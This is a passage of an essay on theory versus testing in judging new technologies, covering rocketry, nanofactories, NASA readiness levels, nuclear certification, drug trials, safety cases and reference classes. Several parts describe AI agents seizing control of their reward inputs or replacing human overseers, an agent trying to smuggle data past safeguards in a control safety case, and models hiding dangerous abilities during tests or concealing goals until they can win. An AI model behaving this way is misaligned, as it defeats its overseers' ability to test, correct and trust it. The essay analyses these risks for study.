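The equation is only part of the case, since it doesn't show whether a fuel tank will burst. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes Drexler as saying that engineers of the early twentieth century could also estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures reasonably well, though they lacked the skill and the metalworking to build them. On this basis, he says, the engineers who studied the question were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, 54 years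 after Tsiolkovsky published.

The rocket example strongly supports the theory-based standard, but Drexler picked it knowing how it turned out. Rockets are also unusually easy to analyse, because one short equation answers most of the question. A nanofactory would have vastly more kinds of parts that could interfere with one another.

### From rockets to ideal agents

Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, applied the method to AI. They pointed out that engineers mostly make AI systems safe by testing them or by proving things about their programs, both of which require a particular system. They wanted to predict the behavior of whole classes of future systems from the systems' mathematical structure.

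Muehlhauser and Hibbard started from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI treats every computable way the universe might be as a computer program. It gives a program that is n bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler universes count for more. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run the full model, so they excluded it from exploratory engineering and relied on finite versions, which a big enough computer could run. A rough approximation of AIXI has played Pac-Man.

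In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of these agents would seize control of their own inputs to get the most reward. Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare them to rats in 1950s experiments, which could press a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their brains and kept pressing it instead of eating. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent rewarded by human users would try to replace them with a mechanism that rewards it more reliably.

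These results apply to real AI systems only under certain conditions, whereas every rocket obeys the conservation of momentum, however badly it is designed. Ring and Orseau's theorem describes an AI system's behaviour only if the system is the kind of agent the theorem is about and can alter its own inputs. Training a neural network with rewards strengthens whatever behaviour earned them. The trained network may or may not choose its actions by predicting future rewards, and engineers can't use the theorem to find out whether it does.

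Drexler's cautious rules suit claims that something is possible, which need only one working example. An engineer who wants at least one workable rocket can throw out every doubtful design and keep the safest. That method doesn't work for predicting what *all* advanced AI systems will do, because a company may build one of the doubtful designs.

Researchers found exceptions to the AI results almost at once. Ring and Orseau themselves found types of agents that would not tamper with their inputs. In 2012 Hibbard showed that an agent can avoid the problem if it has some foreknowledge of its environment, pursues a utility function instead of a reward signal, and defines that function in terms of its own internal model of the world. He was thinking of people who know a drug would please them but refuse it because they foresee how addiction would change what they want.

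The theory does support a more modest claim, that some natural-looking agent designs would go wrong in a specific way. One worked-out example is enough to establish this. Muehlhauser and Hibbard claim little more. They admit that they stretch Drexler's concept and that their models might never lead to useful designs. They compare their work to that of Butler Lampson, who in 1973 used theoretical models to identify the problem of stopping a program from leaking the data it works on, which computer security researchers could then try to solve.

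### Possible, but when?

Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation would have been just as true if nobody had reached orbit until 2057. Exploratory engineering can support a claim that a technology is possible, but it doesn't establish when the technology would be built, how much its development would cost, or how to get from today's tools to the finished machine. Szabo says the purpose of exploratory engineering is to show what can happen, not to predict that it will.

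Drexler knows this, but has found it hard to avoid giving dates. At a Senate hearing in 1992, Al Gore asked him how far off molecular nanotechnology was. Drexler answered that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave but not how fast a research programme would progress. He added that he usually told people fifteen years would not be surprising for major applications. In 2015 he told Open Philanthropy that he did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though a focused effort might produce them, and as of December 2026 nobody has built one.

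Costs raise the same difficulty. *Radical Abundance* estimates that a nanofactory's products would cost about twenty cents a kilogram in materials and energy, after an adjustment for how light they would be. That may be right, but it is the cost of running a factory that already exists. Nobody can work out from physical law how much it would cost to invent the first one.

The economist Robin Hanson admires Drexler and thinks that little in *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong. But in *My Critique Of Drexler* (Hanson, 2013), he objects that Drexler argues carefully that advanced nanotechnology is possible, then offers hardly any argument for expecting it to arrive suddenly, perhaps soon. Hanson warns against confusing "a clear vision with a short distance". The same physics is consistent with technology growing at its present rate for a few more centuries before it reaches the limits Drexler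 describes, or growing ten times more slowly for millennia. Hanson points out that although jet planes can circle the world quickly, this did not mean that the first country with any industry could take over the world.

Hanson guessed that in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation* the world had come 10 to 30 percent of the way, without noticeably speeding up, and that one to three centuries remained. (At a steady pace, his percentages imply about 60 to 240 years.) The guess is shaky because nobody knows how to measure the distance, and because "progress will continue at the same speed" is a surface generalisation of the kind Yudkowsky distrusts. One of Hanson's readers replied that progress could well speed up if intelligent machines did much of the research. But Hanson's main criticism, which doesn't depend on these numbers, is that Drexler had a theory of what molecular machines could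 do and no comparable theory of how fast people would develop them.

In 2007, a reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked three questions about a proposed technology: whether something like it already exists, whether people understand how that thing works, and whether current technology could approach it without new ideas. Drexler's nanotechnology did fairly well because living cells are full of molecular machines, so he compared it to flight in 1900. He compared AI to flight in 1200, because people did not understand intelligence and were not getting close to it. But AI arrived before nanotechnology. His questions were a sensible way to judge how well people understood each technology, but engineers made AI work without that understanding, as they had with the steam engine. He later changed his mind about AI.

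### One hidden flaw

A paper design for a complicated machine almost certainly contains a mistake. Critics of Drexler's method say this makes such designs worthless, because one bad part can stop the machine from working and nobody will find it until they build the machine. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, accept that there will be mistakes but deny that they make the designs worthless, because engineers can usually replace a part that fails with another that does the same job.

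They give a calculation of Drexler's. Suppose a molecular machine needs five subsystems: a motor, a power supply, a vacuum pump, a pressure sensor and a gas-tight wall. Suppose there are ten possible designs for each, and each design has an independent 50 percent chance of working. The chance that all ten motors fail is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the chance that every subsystem has at least one workable design is

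(1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁵ ≈ 0.995

With only one design for each subsystem, the chance would be 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. So a critic can be right that any particular blueprint will probably fail even if Drexler is right that some machine of the kind is possible. Freitas and Merkle recommend choosing designs with many workable variants, so that a fault in one leaves close alternatives. For instance, if a factory can use any arm that holds a molecule in place, it will lack a working arm only if every possible arm fails.

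The 99.5 percent figure holds only if the ten designs fail independently, and designs by the same person using the same models may not. If friction between molecular parts were far higher than the models predict, all ten motors might overheat. A 20 percent chance of some shared error that ruins every design for one of the subsystems would lower the chance of success to about 80 percent, and adding a hundred more motors of the same kind would not raise it. Having fewer real alternatives also lowers the chance of success. With three designs for each subsystem instead of ten, it is only 51 percent, even with no shared error.

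Phoenix, who worked at an organisation that studied molecular manufacturing, thought the burden of proof should fall on the critics. He argued that scientists who can't name a specific error should say "I don't know", and that any who insist the machines can't work should have to identify an error. That is fair to a critic with no argument, but critics' failure to find an error is good evidence only if enough of them have looked. If careful reviewers would find a fatal flaw 80 percent of the time and would never condemn a sound design, then finding no flaw multiplies the odds that the design is sound by 5. If hardly anyone has read the design closely, and the chance of catching a flaw is only 10 percent, the factor is about 1.1. Reviewers who trust the designer's friction model will also probably miss any mistake in it, which an experimenter could find by measuring the friction in one real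 bearing.

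## The case for requiring calculation and test together

Supporters of a third position think that anyone who has to decide about a new technology should use both standards, calculation first and then test. For example, an engineer would calculate the friction in a molecular bearing and then measure it in a real one. Calculations and tests tend to miss different mistakes. A calculation may leave out an unknown force, while a test may succeed because of a faulty meter.

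Suppose an agency receives 100 designs for a new machine, and only 10 of them would work. A calculation costs 1 unit of money and a test costs 50. Each method catches 80 percent of the bad designs and never rejects a good one. If the agency tests every design, it spends 5,000 units and approves 18 bad designs along with the 10 good ones. If it calculates first and tests only the 28 designs that pass, it spends 1,500 units and approves about 4 bad designs along with the 10 good ones.

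The advantage shrinks if the calculation and the test share a mistake, or if the calculation rules out good designs. According to LeCun, researchers made the second error when they abandoned neural networks because nobody could prove that training would work.

Calculating first also makes the test more informative, because an engineer who predicts the result can turn out to be wrong, whereas almost anyone can explain a result after seeing it. Institutions that have to approve spacecraft, weapons, drugs and AI models have written rules for combining theory with outcomes, and these rules differ in what they require of each.

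### NASA's nine levels

NASA began grading the readiness of new technologies in the 1970s. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) describes the nine levels that NASA and many companies now use. The table shows each level and the records that NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* lists for completing it.

| Level | State of the technology | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists have observed the basic principles | A peer-reviewed publication |
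| 2 | Someone has proposed a use for them | A description of feasibility and benefit |
| 3 | Analysis and laboratory work support the key function | Results that confirm predictions of key quantities |
| 4 | Parts work in a laboratory | Test results that agree with predictions |
| 5 | Parts work in realistic conditions | The same, plus what scaling up will require |
| 6 | A model or prototype works in realistic conditions | Test results that agree with predictions |
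| 7 | A prototype works where the real system will operate | Test results that agree with predictions |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its tests | Test results that verify the predictions |
| 9 | The system has done its job on a real mission | Results from the mission |

A technology can reach level 2 without a laboratory test, though even level 1 requires someone to have observed something. For the laser-driven probe, that observation could be the pressure of light, and level 2 would be the proposal to push a sail with it. Mankins writes that level 3 must include both analysis and laboratory work to check the analysis, so an engineer would calculate how hot the sail should get and then shine a laser at a piece of it. Without laboratory tests, Drexler's nanofactory would stay at level 2 however good his calculations were. It might still be possible, since the scale measures only how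 close a technology is to being ready for use.

From level 4 to level 8, test results must also agree with what the engineers predicted. An examiner who didn't accept predictions from rules of thumb might have kept Newcomen's steam engine at level 2 for a century while it pumped water out of mines. The requirement makes more sense for spacecraft, because engineers who can't predict what a part will do on the ground have little reason to expect it to do the same thing in orbit. At level 9, predictions are no longer required, and only the results of real missions count.

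The order also saves money. Mankins rates the cost of the first two levels as very low, and says that level 8 is typically the most expensive. But some earlier tests are expensive too. He gives the example of a radiator that would cool a spacecraft using liquid droplets. Weightlessness, vacuum and heat would all affect the droplets, so engineers would have to fly a working model in space to reach level 6. He adds that projects sometimes skip levels 6 and 7, which serve more to reassure managers than to answer research questions.

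NASA also limits how much equipment's past flights count towards its rating. If engineers reuse the equipment in a different design and environment, it drops from level 9 to level 5, at least until they have compared the new conditions with the old. NASA rates a whole system at the level of its least ready part.

*Technology readiness levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) draws on interviews with staff at seven organisations, including NASA, BP and Google, and lists 15 problems with the technology readiness level (TRL) scale. One is that the levels are partly a matter of opinion. A manager at the tractor maker John Deere said that "the person who favors the technology will interpret the TRL higher" than everyone else. At the aircraft maker Bombardier, one reviewer may ask for a test while another thinks a simulation will do. People can therefore agree to use the scale and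 still disagree about when theory is enough. The guidelines also don't cover the common case of a technology that passes some tests and fails others.

Rating a system by its least ready part can cause needless alarm. A BP manager described an entire blowout preventer, the device that seals an oil well in an emergency, that was rated at level 3 because nobody had tested its new valves under the sea. A session in a pressure chamber could quickly have raised the valves to level 5. It is more dangerous to grade the parts separately and overlook the connections between them. Another BP manager said that many of the big mistakes he had seen in 18 years came from those connections.

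There is some evidence that the scale helps. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 US defence programmes. Those whose technologies had reached level 7 by the start of system development finished almost on time and on budget. On average, the others cost 32 percent more to develop than planned and fell 20 months behind schedule. The comparison was not randomised, though, and the programmes that did better may have been easier.

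### Certifying weapons without exploding them

NASA can usually run the test it wants, but the US nuclear weapons laboratories have not been able to test weapons by exploding them since 1992, when the country began a unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing. Physicists also relied on calculation before the first nuclear test in 1945, but after that they could check their calculations against explosions. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the laboratories began in 2001 to develop a common method for certifying the weapons without explosions, called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), and the agency that oversees them made it the principal method.

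The idea is close to Drexler's margins of safety. A device works in stages, and each stage has to deliver enough for the next one to start. The margin M is the gap between what the experts expect a stage to deliver and the least that would be enough. The uncertainty U is how far off their figures could be. If the ratio M/U is well above 1, the stage should work even if the figures are wrong by as much as the experts think possible.

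Suppose that a stage has to deliver at least 100 units of energy and that the best calculation gives 130, so M is 30. The figure could be off by 9 units because of variations in manufacturing, and by 12 because of gaps in the physics. If the two errors are independent, they combine to give

U = √(9² + 12²) = 15

and M/U is 2. If both errors could push the result in the same direction, it is safer to add them, which makes U 21 and lowers the ratio to about 1.4. Now suppose that the device ages, so that the expected energy falls to 115 and the uncertainty grows to 20. The ratio is then 15/20, or 0.75. The device would probably still work, because 115 is more than 100, but the laboratory could no longer be confident of it.

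Drexler's engineer could allow for uncertainty by choosing a 50 percent margin. The laboratories can't redesign a weapon so freely without testing it, so they have to estimate the uncertainty. They do this with computer models, the records of more than a thousand explosive tests from before the moratorium, and new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. According to the National Academies, the directors of the three laboratories must tell the Secretary of Energy by letter every year whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and whether the country needs to resume testing to keep them so.

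The main objection is that scientists tuned the models on the old tests, adjusting numbers that nobody can derive from theory until the models reproduced the results. A model with ten such numbers can often match ten old tests even if its physics is wrong, so the match is weak evidence that it will predict an eleventh. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the method in 2004 and noted that the moratorium rules out direct experimental verification.

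The laboratories could set aside some old tests, tune the models on the rest, and then try to predict the results of those set aside. This helps, although the people doing it may already know the results. It helps less with ageing, because most of the old tests used fairly new weapons. The estimate of uncertainty also can't include an effect nobody has thought of, so the ratio may look adequate when it isn't.

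In the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, an expert committee nevertheless found the method "sound and valuable". But according to the Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, the laboratories explicitly applied it in 2007 to only one performance measure for each warhead, the one they assumed to be most important. They also kept their older assessment methods. The method is most convincing for weapons close to designs that once exploded as predicted, and it would provide much weaker evidence for an entirely new design.

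### Mechanisms and trials in medicine

Drug companies can test their products directly, and regulators insist on it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires laboratory and animal results before a company can try a new drug on people. Since 1962 it has also required controlled trials showing that the drug works, though the company need not know why it works. Theory helps in choosing which drugs to put through trials, but approval depends on the trial results.

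Doctors have long disagreed about how much weight to give theory. In the early 1990s, the founders of evidence-based medicine argued that a plausible account of how a treatment acts in the body (its mechanism) is not enough reason to use it. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is one of the best examples supporting their view.

People who have survived a heart attack often have extra, early heartbeats, and those who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would save lives. The FDA had approved two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, to treat irregular heartbeats, and many doctors were already prescribing them.

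The trial's organisers began recruiting heart attack survivors in 1987. They first gave each patient a drug to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. Only patients in whom it did went on to the main comparison, so the drugs had done what the theory required in everyone compared. The organisers then randomly assigned these patients to keep taking the drug or to take a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which they were getting.

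The organisers stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989. Echt and colleagues published the full figures in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of the 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 who did not take it.

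The doctors were right that the extra beats predicted death and that the drugs suppressed them. But nobody had shown that suppressing the beats would prevent the deaths. The beats may have been mostly a sign of a damaged heart, and doctors already knew that such drugs could sometimes cause dangerous rhythms. A defender of reasoning from mechanisms can fairly say that this was a poor theory with a gap in it, and that we can learn little about good theories from its failure. However, it had convinced a great many doctors, and it took a trial to expose the gap.

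Trials can also mislead, especially when the treatment has no plausible way of working. In 2000 the Israeli physician Leonard Leibovici took the records of 3,393 patients who had had bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996, divided them at random into two groups, and had someone pray for one group. The patients in that group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, and both differences were statistically significant, although the prayers came at least four years after the infections. The *British Medical Journal* published the result in 2001. Leibovici later explained that when a treatment is almost certain not to work, a trial will hardly change the odds and nobody should run one.

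Bayes' rule supports him, for the same reason that one good demonstration could not make an energy-creating motor believable. If researchers test a thousand worthless treatments in trials that find a benefit by chance 5 percent of the time, about fifty will appear to work.

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a cause in medicine requires evidence of both a correlation between treatment and recovery and a mechanism that could explain it. If regulators applied this strictly, they would reject some good drugs. Doctors gave patients aspirin for more than seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. It seems better to require a known mechanism only if a treatment's claimed effect would otherwise conflict with something well established.

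### Safety cases

A drug trial measures safety by counting the people the drug has harmed, but the operator of an oil platform can't measure safety that way. In 1988 an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, a platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Britain then began to require every offshore operator to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear and aviation regulators use safety cases too.

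*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three components of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is what establishes the facts, such as test results. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it contains most of the theory.

*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical company that uses an AI agent internally and claims that the agent won't smuggle out confidential data. To get evidence, a team of testers builds versions of the agent that try to do so in an imitation of the company's systems, and counts how often the safeguards stop them. The company then has to argue that the testers got the agent to try as hard and as skilfully as it could, that the safeguards work at least as well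 in real use, and that it was cautious in extending the results. This argument matters because the test results may be excellent and the claim still false if the real systems have a weakness that the imitation lacked.

Engineers can write a safety case for an aircraft before it flies because they designed it to a specification and know how each part behaves. They list the ways it could fail and deal with each one. Lee and colleagues argue that this method fails for modern AI. Developers train a model on a simple task, such as predicting the next piece of text, and find out afterwards what it can do. Its behaviour may also change with its instructions, with further training, or with supplier updates that the user doesn't control. Developers therefore find some of the hazards through the same tests that are meant to show the hazards are under control.

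NASA's engineers predict a result and then check it, but AI developers often have no prediction to check. A good test result then shows only that the model did nothing alarming under the conditions tested. Lee and colleagues sensibly recommend updating a safety case continually as new results come in, but this can't help with a hazard that nobody has thought to test for.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally these would be full safety cases, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Its *Managing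 frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes layers of safeguards, such as isolating models during research and monitoring what they do. The company also requires a safety review of a model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

In a safety case for AI, the company that wants to release the model would also write the argument for its safety, and an aircraft accident suggests how this can go wrong. In 2006 a Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Experts had completed a safety case for the Nimrod shortly before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that they had missed the design flaws behind the fire. They had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and this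 made them careless about the formal argument.

### When the theory and the test disagree

People who require both calculation and test still need a rule for what to do when the results differ. NASA's engineers can hold a component at its current readiness level until they find out why it did not behave as predicted. That works well when a mission can wait or use an older part, but a doctor still has to decide what to prescribe in the meantime.

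Always ranking one kind of evidence above the other doesn't work either. Doctors were right to believe the heart trial over the theory that suppressing extra beats saves lives, and right to believe ordinary physics over the trial of prayer. If they had always trusted trials over theories, they would have been wrong about prayer, and under the opposite rule they would have kept heart patients on drugs that were killing them.

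Bayes' rule can give the right answer in both cases if people start with reasonable odds. Suppose doctors had put the odds that the heart drugs did more harm than good at 1 to 20, and the death counts were 1,000 times more likely if this was true. The odds of harm would then rise to 50 to 1. The odds that a prayer can shorten a fever that ended years ago start so low that one trial makes almost no difference. The doctors' theory about heartbeats was a plausible guess with an untested step, whereas an enormous amount of experience supports the view that causes come before their effects.

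Reasonable numbers are harder to find for an advanced AI model. Suppose a critic argues from theory that the model could hide a dangerous ability during tests, and the company runs a hundred tests and finds nothing. The tests would have found nothing even if the critic is right, but if he is wrong, the company is holding back a useful product because of a guess. A complete safety case would include both the argument and the test results, but the reviewers would still have to decide which to believe.

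## Whether past outcomes apply to a new kind of case

Passing a hundred tests is evidence of how an AI model will behave in future only if its future circumstances resemble the tests. Anyone who judges a new machine by past results has to make a similar assumption. People who prefer outcomes tend to treat this assumption as harmless, while those who prefer theory reply that it is itself a theory, and often a bad one.

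### A promoter with a perfect record

In Yudkowsky's dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), a spokesman for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated tells an audience that everyone who invested with Bernie Bankman got back 144 percent of their money after two years, or 20 percent growth a year. He claims to be reporting pure observation and says that anyone who expects a different result must be relying on elaborate theories about Bankman's motives and accounts, which nobody has seen.

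A character called the Epistemologist replies that the spokesman is confusing the observation that Bankman paid his past investors with the prediction that he will pay the next ones, which nobody has observed yet. To get from the observation to the prediction, the spokesman needs a rule that if Bankman paid before, he will pay again. Nobody has observed that rule either, so it has to be weighed against other theories.

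Bankman may be investing brilliantly and sharing the profits, or he may be paying old investors with new investors' money. Both theories predict the payments that people have seen, so the record has a Bayes factor of about 1 and hardly changes the odds that Bankman is honest. The Epistemologist thinks those odds start low, because a reliable 20 percent every year is extremely hard to earn and it is fairly common for people to behave well while the stakes are small.

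Such a scheme can have a perfect record until the day it collapses. Suppose investors have to wait two years for their money, and the number of people who have ever invested doubles every six months. Over two years the number doubles four times, so on any day only 1 investor in 16 has waited long enough to collect. If the scheme collapses that day, those investors have received 144 percent, and the rest lose their money.

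The spokesman also complains that the Epistemologist won't say whether the scheme will fail within two years, whereas his own prediction is definite and easy to test. The Epistemologist responds with the example of a coin found in the street. The theory that it always lands heads is easier to refute than the theory that it is fair, but that is no reason to believe it.

A third character, the Scientist, still feels that the spokesman's forecast is closer to the data. He suggests that people should extend observations only to cases in the same context. He wouldn't expect Bankman to go on paying after a nuclear war, for example. The Epistemologist says he can also appeal to a change of context, because frauds have a phase of attracting money and a phase of taking it, and all the observations of Bankman come from the first phase.

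The Scientist then proposes using only the obvious context. The Epistemologist answers that the calendar is as obvious as any context, yet nobody would accept that measurements of the electron's mass made before 2025 have no bearing on its mass afterwards. Finally, the Scientist asks for contexts supported by theories that rest on direct observation. This would rule out one of his own earlier arguments, that the payments must stop when all the protons in the universe have decayed, because nobody has seen a proton decay. The Epistemologist concludes that there is "no non-theory-laden notion of a ‘context’".

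He concedes that if people had only a column of Bankman's payments and knew nothing else about the world, 144 percent would be the best guess for the next one. Assuming that a past pattern will continue also works well for the electron, which has no known parts and which no other evidence suggests will change. It works badly for Bankman because people know a good deal about investments and fraud, which the spokesman wants them to ignore.

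Yudkowsky argues against inferring from the good behaviour of today's AI models that later superintelligences will also behave well. He imagines models that are too weak to plan against anyone, then models clever enough to hide their goals, and eventually models that act on those goals because they expect to win. As Anthropic also concedes, good behaviour in the early stages would be consistent with both a safe future and a disastrous one.

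### Choosing another record

Said Achmiz, one of the dialogue's readers, thought that the Epistemologist had made his job too hard. Achmiz's simpler argument defeats the spokesman on the spokesman's own terms. He wrote that people who offer such lucrative deals have usually turned out to be cheats, so if the future resembles the past, Bankman is probably a cheat too.

Another reader objected that this argument also contains some theory. The spokesman compares Bankman's next payment with his earlier ones, while Achmiz compares Bankman with other people who made amazing offers, and somebody has to decide which comparison is better. Achmiz replied that common sense is usually enough. A third reader thought the spokesman's argument fails either way, because if two sets of observations lead to opposite predictions, observation alone can't support his prediction.

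This last point seems right, and it is enough to refute the promoter without any deep theory. But it doesn't settle which past cases to use for comparison, and common sense helps less with that choice for a new technology than for an investment fraud. When someone asked Achmiz what his method implied about people who predict disaster from technology, he said that prophets of doom in general have a poor record. He thought the narrower group who had warned about technology had a better one, and counted the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, among those who were right.

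Several readers complained that serious sceptics about AI risk don't argue like the spokesman, because these sceptics look at more than one kind of evidence, including failed predictions that human-level AI was imminent. The most detailed critic praised the investment story but called the AI part poor, saying that Yudkowsky refuted a weak argument and left the impression that he had refuted better ones too.

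One of the better arguments is that the behaviour of today's models is at least some evidence about later models. If today's models had been very hard to steer, people would rightly have become more worried. By Bayes' rule, finding them fairly easy to steer should make people less worried, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose today's models had a 95 percent chance of behaving well if later models will be safe, and an 80 percent chance if they won't. Good behaviour then multiplies the odds that later models will be safe by 0.95 divided by 0.8, or about 1.2. Yudkowsky could accept this and still think the evidence is far too weak to rely on.

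### The outside view

Psychologists have studied when people forecast better by ignoring the details of a case. Forecasting from those details is called the inside view, and forecasting from the outcomes of a group of similar cases, known as a reference class, is called the outside view.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who named the two views with Amos Tversky, learned the difference from a failure of his own. *Beware the ‘inside view’* describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write an Israeli school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how much longer a full draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox, who had guessed about two years a few minutes earlier, realised that about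 40 percent of those teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

The team carried on and finished eight years later, and no school ever used the book. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures "surely a fluke" and does not count it as evidence for the outside view. He argues more generally that a well-chosen class of past cases gives a rough estimate, because it includes the effects of illnesses, divorces and bureaucratic delays that nobody can foresee individually. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, add that people tend to see their own problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past.

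Large building projects provide better evidence. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, reports that rail projects cost on average 44.7 percent more than planners had forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8 percent more, and roads 20.4 percent more. Rail lines attracted only about half the passengers forecast. Cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years, although planners had better data and models. Flyvbjerg recommends collecting similar past projects, working out the spread of their results, and placing the new project within that spread. This corrects for planners who are honestly optimistic and for those who understate costs to win approval, since neither can affect what earlier projects cost.

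A forecaster can also combine the two views. The usual formula is

forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

where r runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well such estimates have matched results before. Lovallo and Kahneman gave an example in 2003, which *The outside view*, a chapter of an online textbook, reproduces. Similar films earn $40 million on average, a studio executive expects $95 million from a new one, and r is 0.6. The formula gives $73 million. (Lovallo and Kahneman got $62 million by applying the 0.6 the wrong way round, so that a perfectly reliable estimate would have counted for nothing.) For a new kind of machine, nobody knows what r should be, because there are few or no earlier estimates of the same sort to check.

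The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested forecasts of politics and economics for almost 20 years. *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of his 2005 book of that name, describes how he asked experts to rate the chances of three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining at the next election. On the whole, the experts did no better than crude rules that projected the recent past forward. More broadly, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) note in *The psychology of intelligence analysis* that intuitive predictions often do worse than simple statistical models on questions as different as graduate admissions and parole violations.

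Tetlock and his colleagues then entered a team, the Good Judgment Project, in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent. Besides the use of reference classes, the training covered several other habits, such as averaging different estimates, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the outside view. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* lists 15 factors associated with accurate forecasts, in rough order of importance and confidence. The outside view comes twelfth, and expertise in the subject sixth.

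These studies covered elections, growth rates, building costs and completion times. There are many past cases of each, and forecasters usually learn the answer within a few years. None of the studies tested whether the outside view can predict if a new kind of machine will work. Flyvbjerg admits that the method may miss unprecedented results, and that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technologies. He points out that most projects are new to the people running them but use well-known technology.

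An article in McKinsey Quarterly claims that companies can find a reference class even for a ground-breaking invention. Its example is EMI, which brought the CT scanner to market, lost money on it and eventually gave up. EMI could have estimated its chances of making a profit by looking at other companies' launches of new devices. Those launches would have been much less help in judging whether a computer could turn X-ray readings into a picture of a slice of the brain.

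### Fifty failures in a row

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a chance from a short record. If something has succeeded s times in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule follows from Bayes' rule if every possible success rate, from 0 to 100 percent, seems equally likely before the first attempt. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 50 straight failures, the chance of success on the next attempt is therefore 1 in 52, or about 2 percent.

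That sounds discouraging, but it applies only to the next attempt. The chance that the next 50 attempts also fail is

51/52 × 52/53 × ... × 100/101 = 51/101

or about 50 percent, so a success somewhere among them is about as likely as not. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested a similar rule for trends: with no other information, expect a trend to last about as long again as it has lasted already. Others pointed out that this fails for investment schemes, since they grow so fast that most people meet them near the end.

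The result of Laplace's rule also depends on which attempts you count. The table uses hypothetical numbers for an inventor who has designed a powered flying machine from careful measurements of lift and is about to test it.

| Reference class | Attempts | Successes | Chance that the next one flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts at powered flight, including with muscle power | 500 | 0 | 1 in 502 (0.2%) |
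| Machines with engines | 50 | 0 | 1 in 52 (2%) |
| Machines with engines, built from measured data | 3 | 0 | 1 in 5 (20%) |
| All machines built from measured data, including gliders | 10 | 7 | 8 in 12 (67%) |

The inventor's machine belongs to all four classes, and the highest estimate is more than 300 times the lowest. Choosing among the classes is called the reference class problem, and the arithmetic can't settle it because it is the same in every row. Someone who chooses the last row believes that lift works the same way on a glider as on a powered machine and that getting the lift right is the hard part. Those beliefs are a small theory of flight, and they may be wrong, for instance if engines are still too heavy.

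After 50 failures, the rule would also give the next perpetual motion machine a 1 in 52 chance of working, because it uses only the number of past successes and failures, not the conservation of energy.

Readers of a LessWrong post on reference classes discussed a standard remedy: using only the cases that belong to all the proposed classes. This makes the cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them. In the table, only three cases are machines that had engines and were built from measured data. If there were none, Laplace's rule would give a 1 in 2 chance of success, which reflects only the starting assumption that every success rate is equally likely.

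Lovallo and Kahneman advise choosing a class of past cases that is broad enough to have useful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable to the new case. In their example, a manager is planning a chemical plant that will use a new process. The natural class is other plants that make the same chemical, but they think the manager may do better with plants that used new processes to make different chemicals, because the newness of the process may affect the outcome more than the product does. This is good advice, but following it requires an opinion about what causes plants to fail.

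### Where does advanced AI belong?

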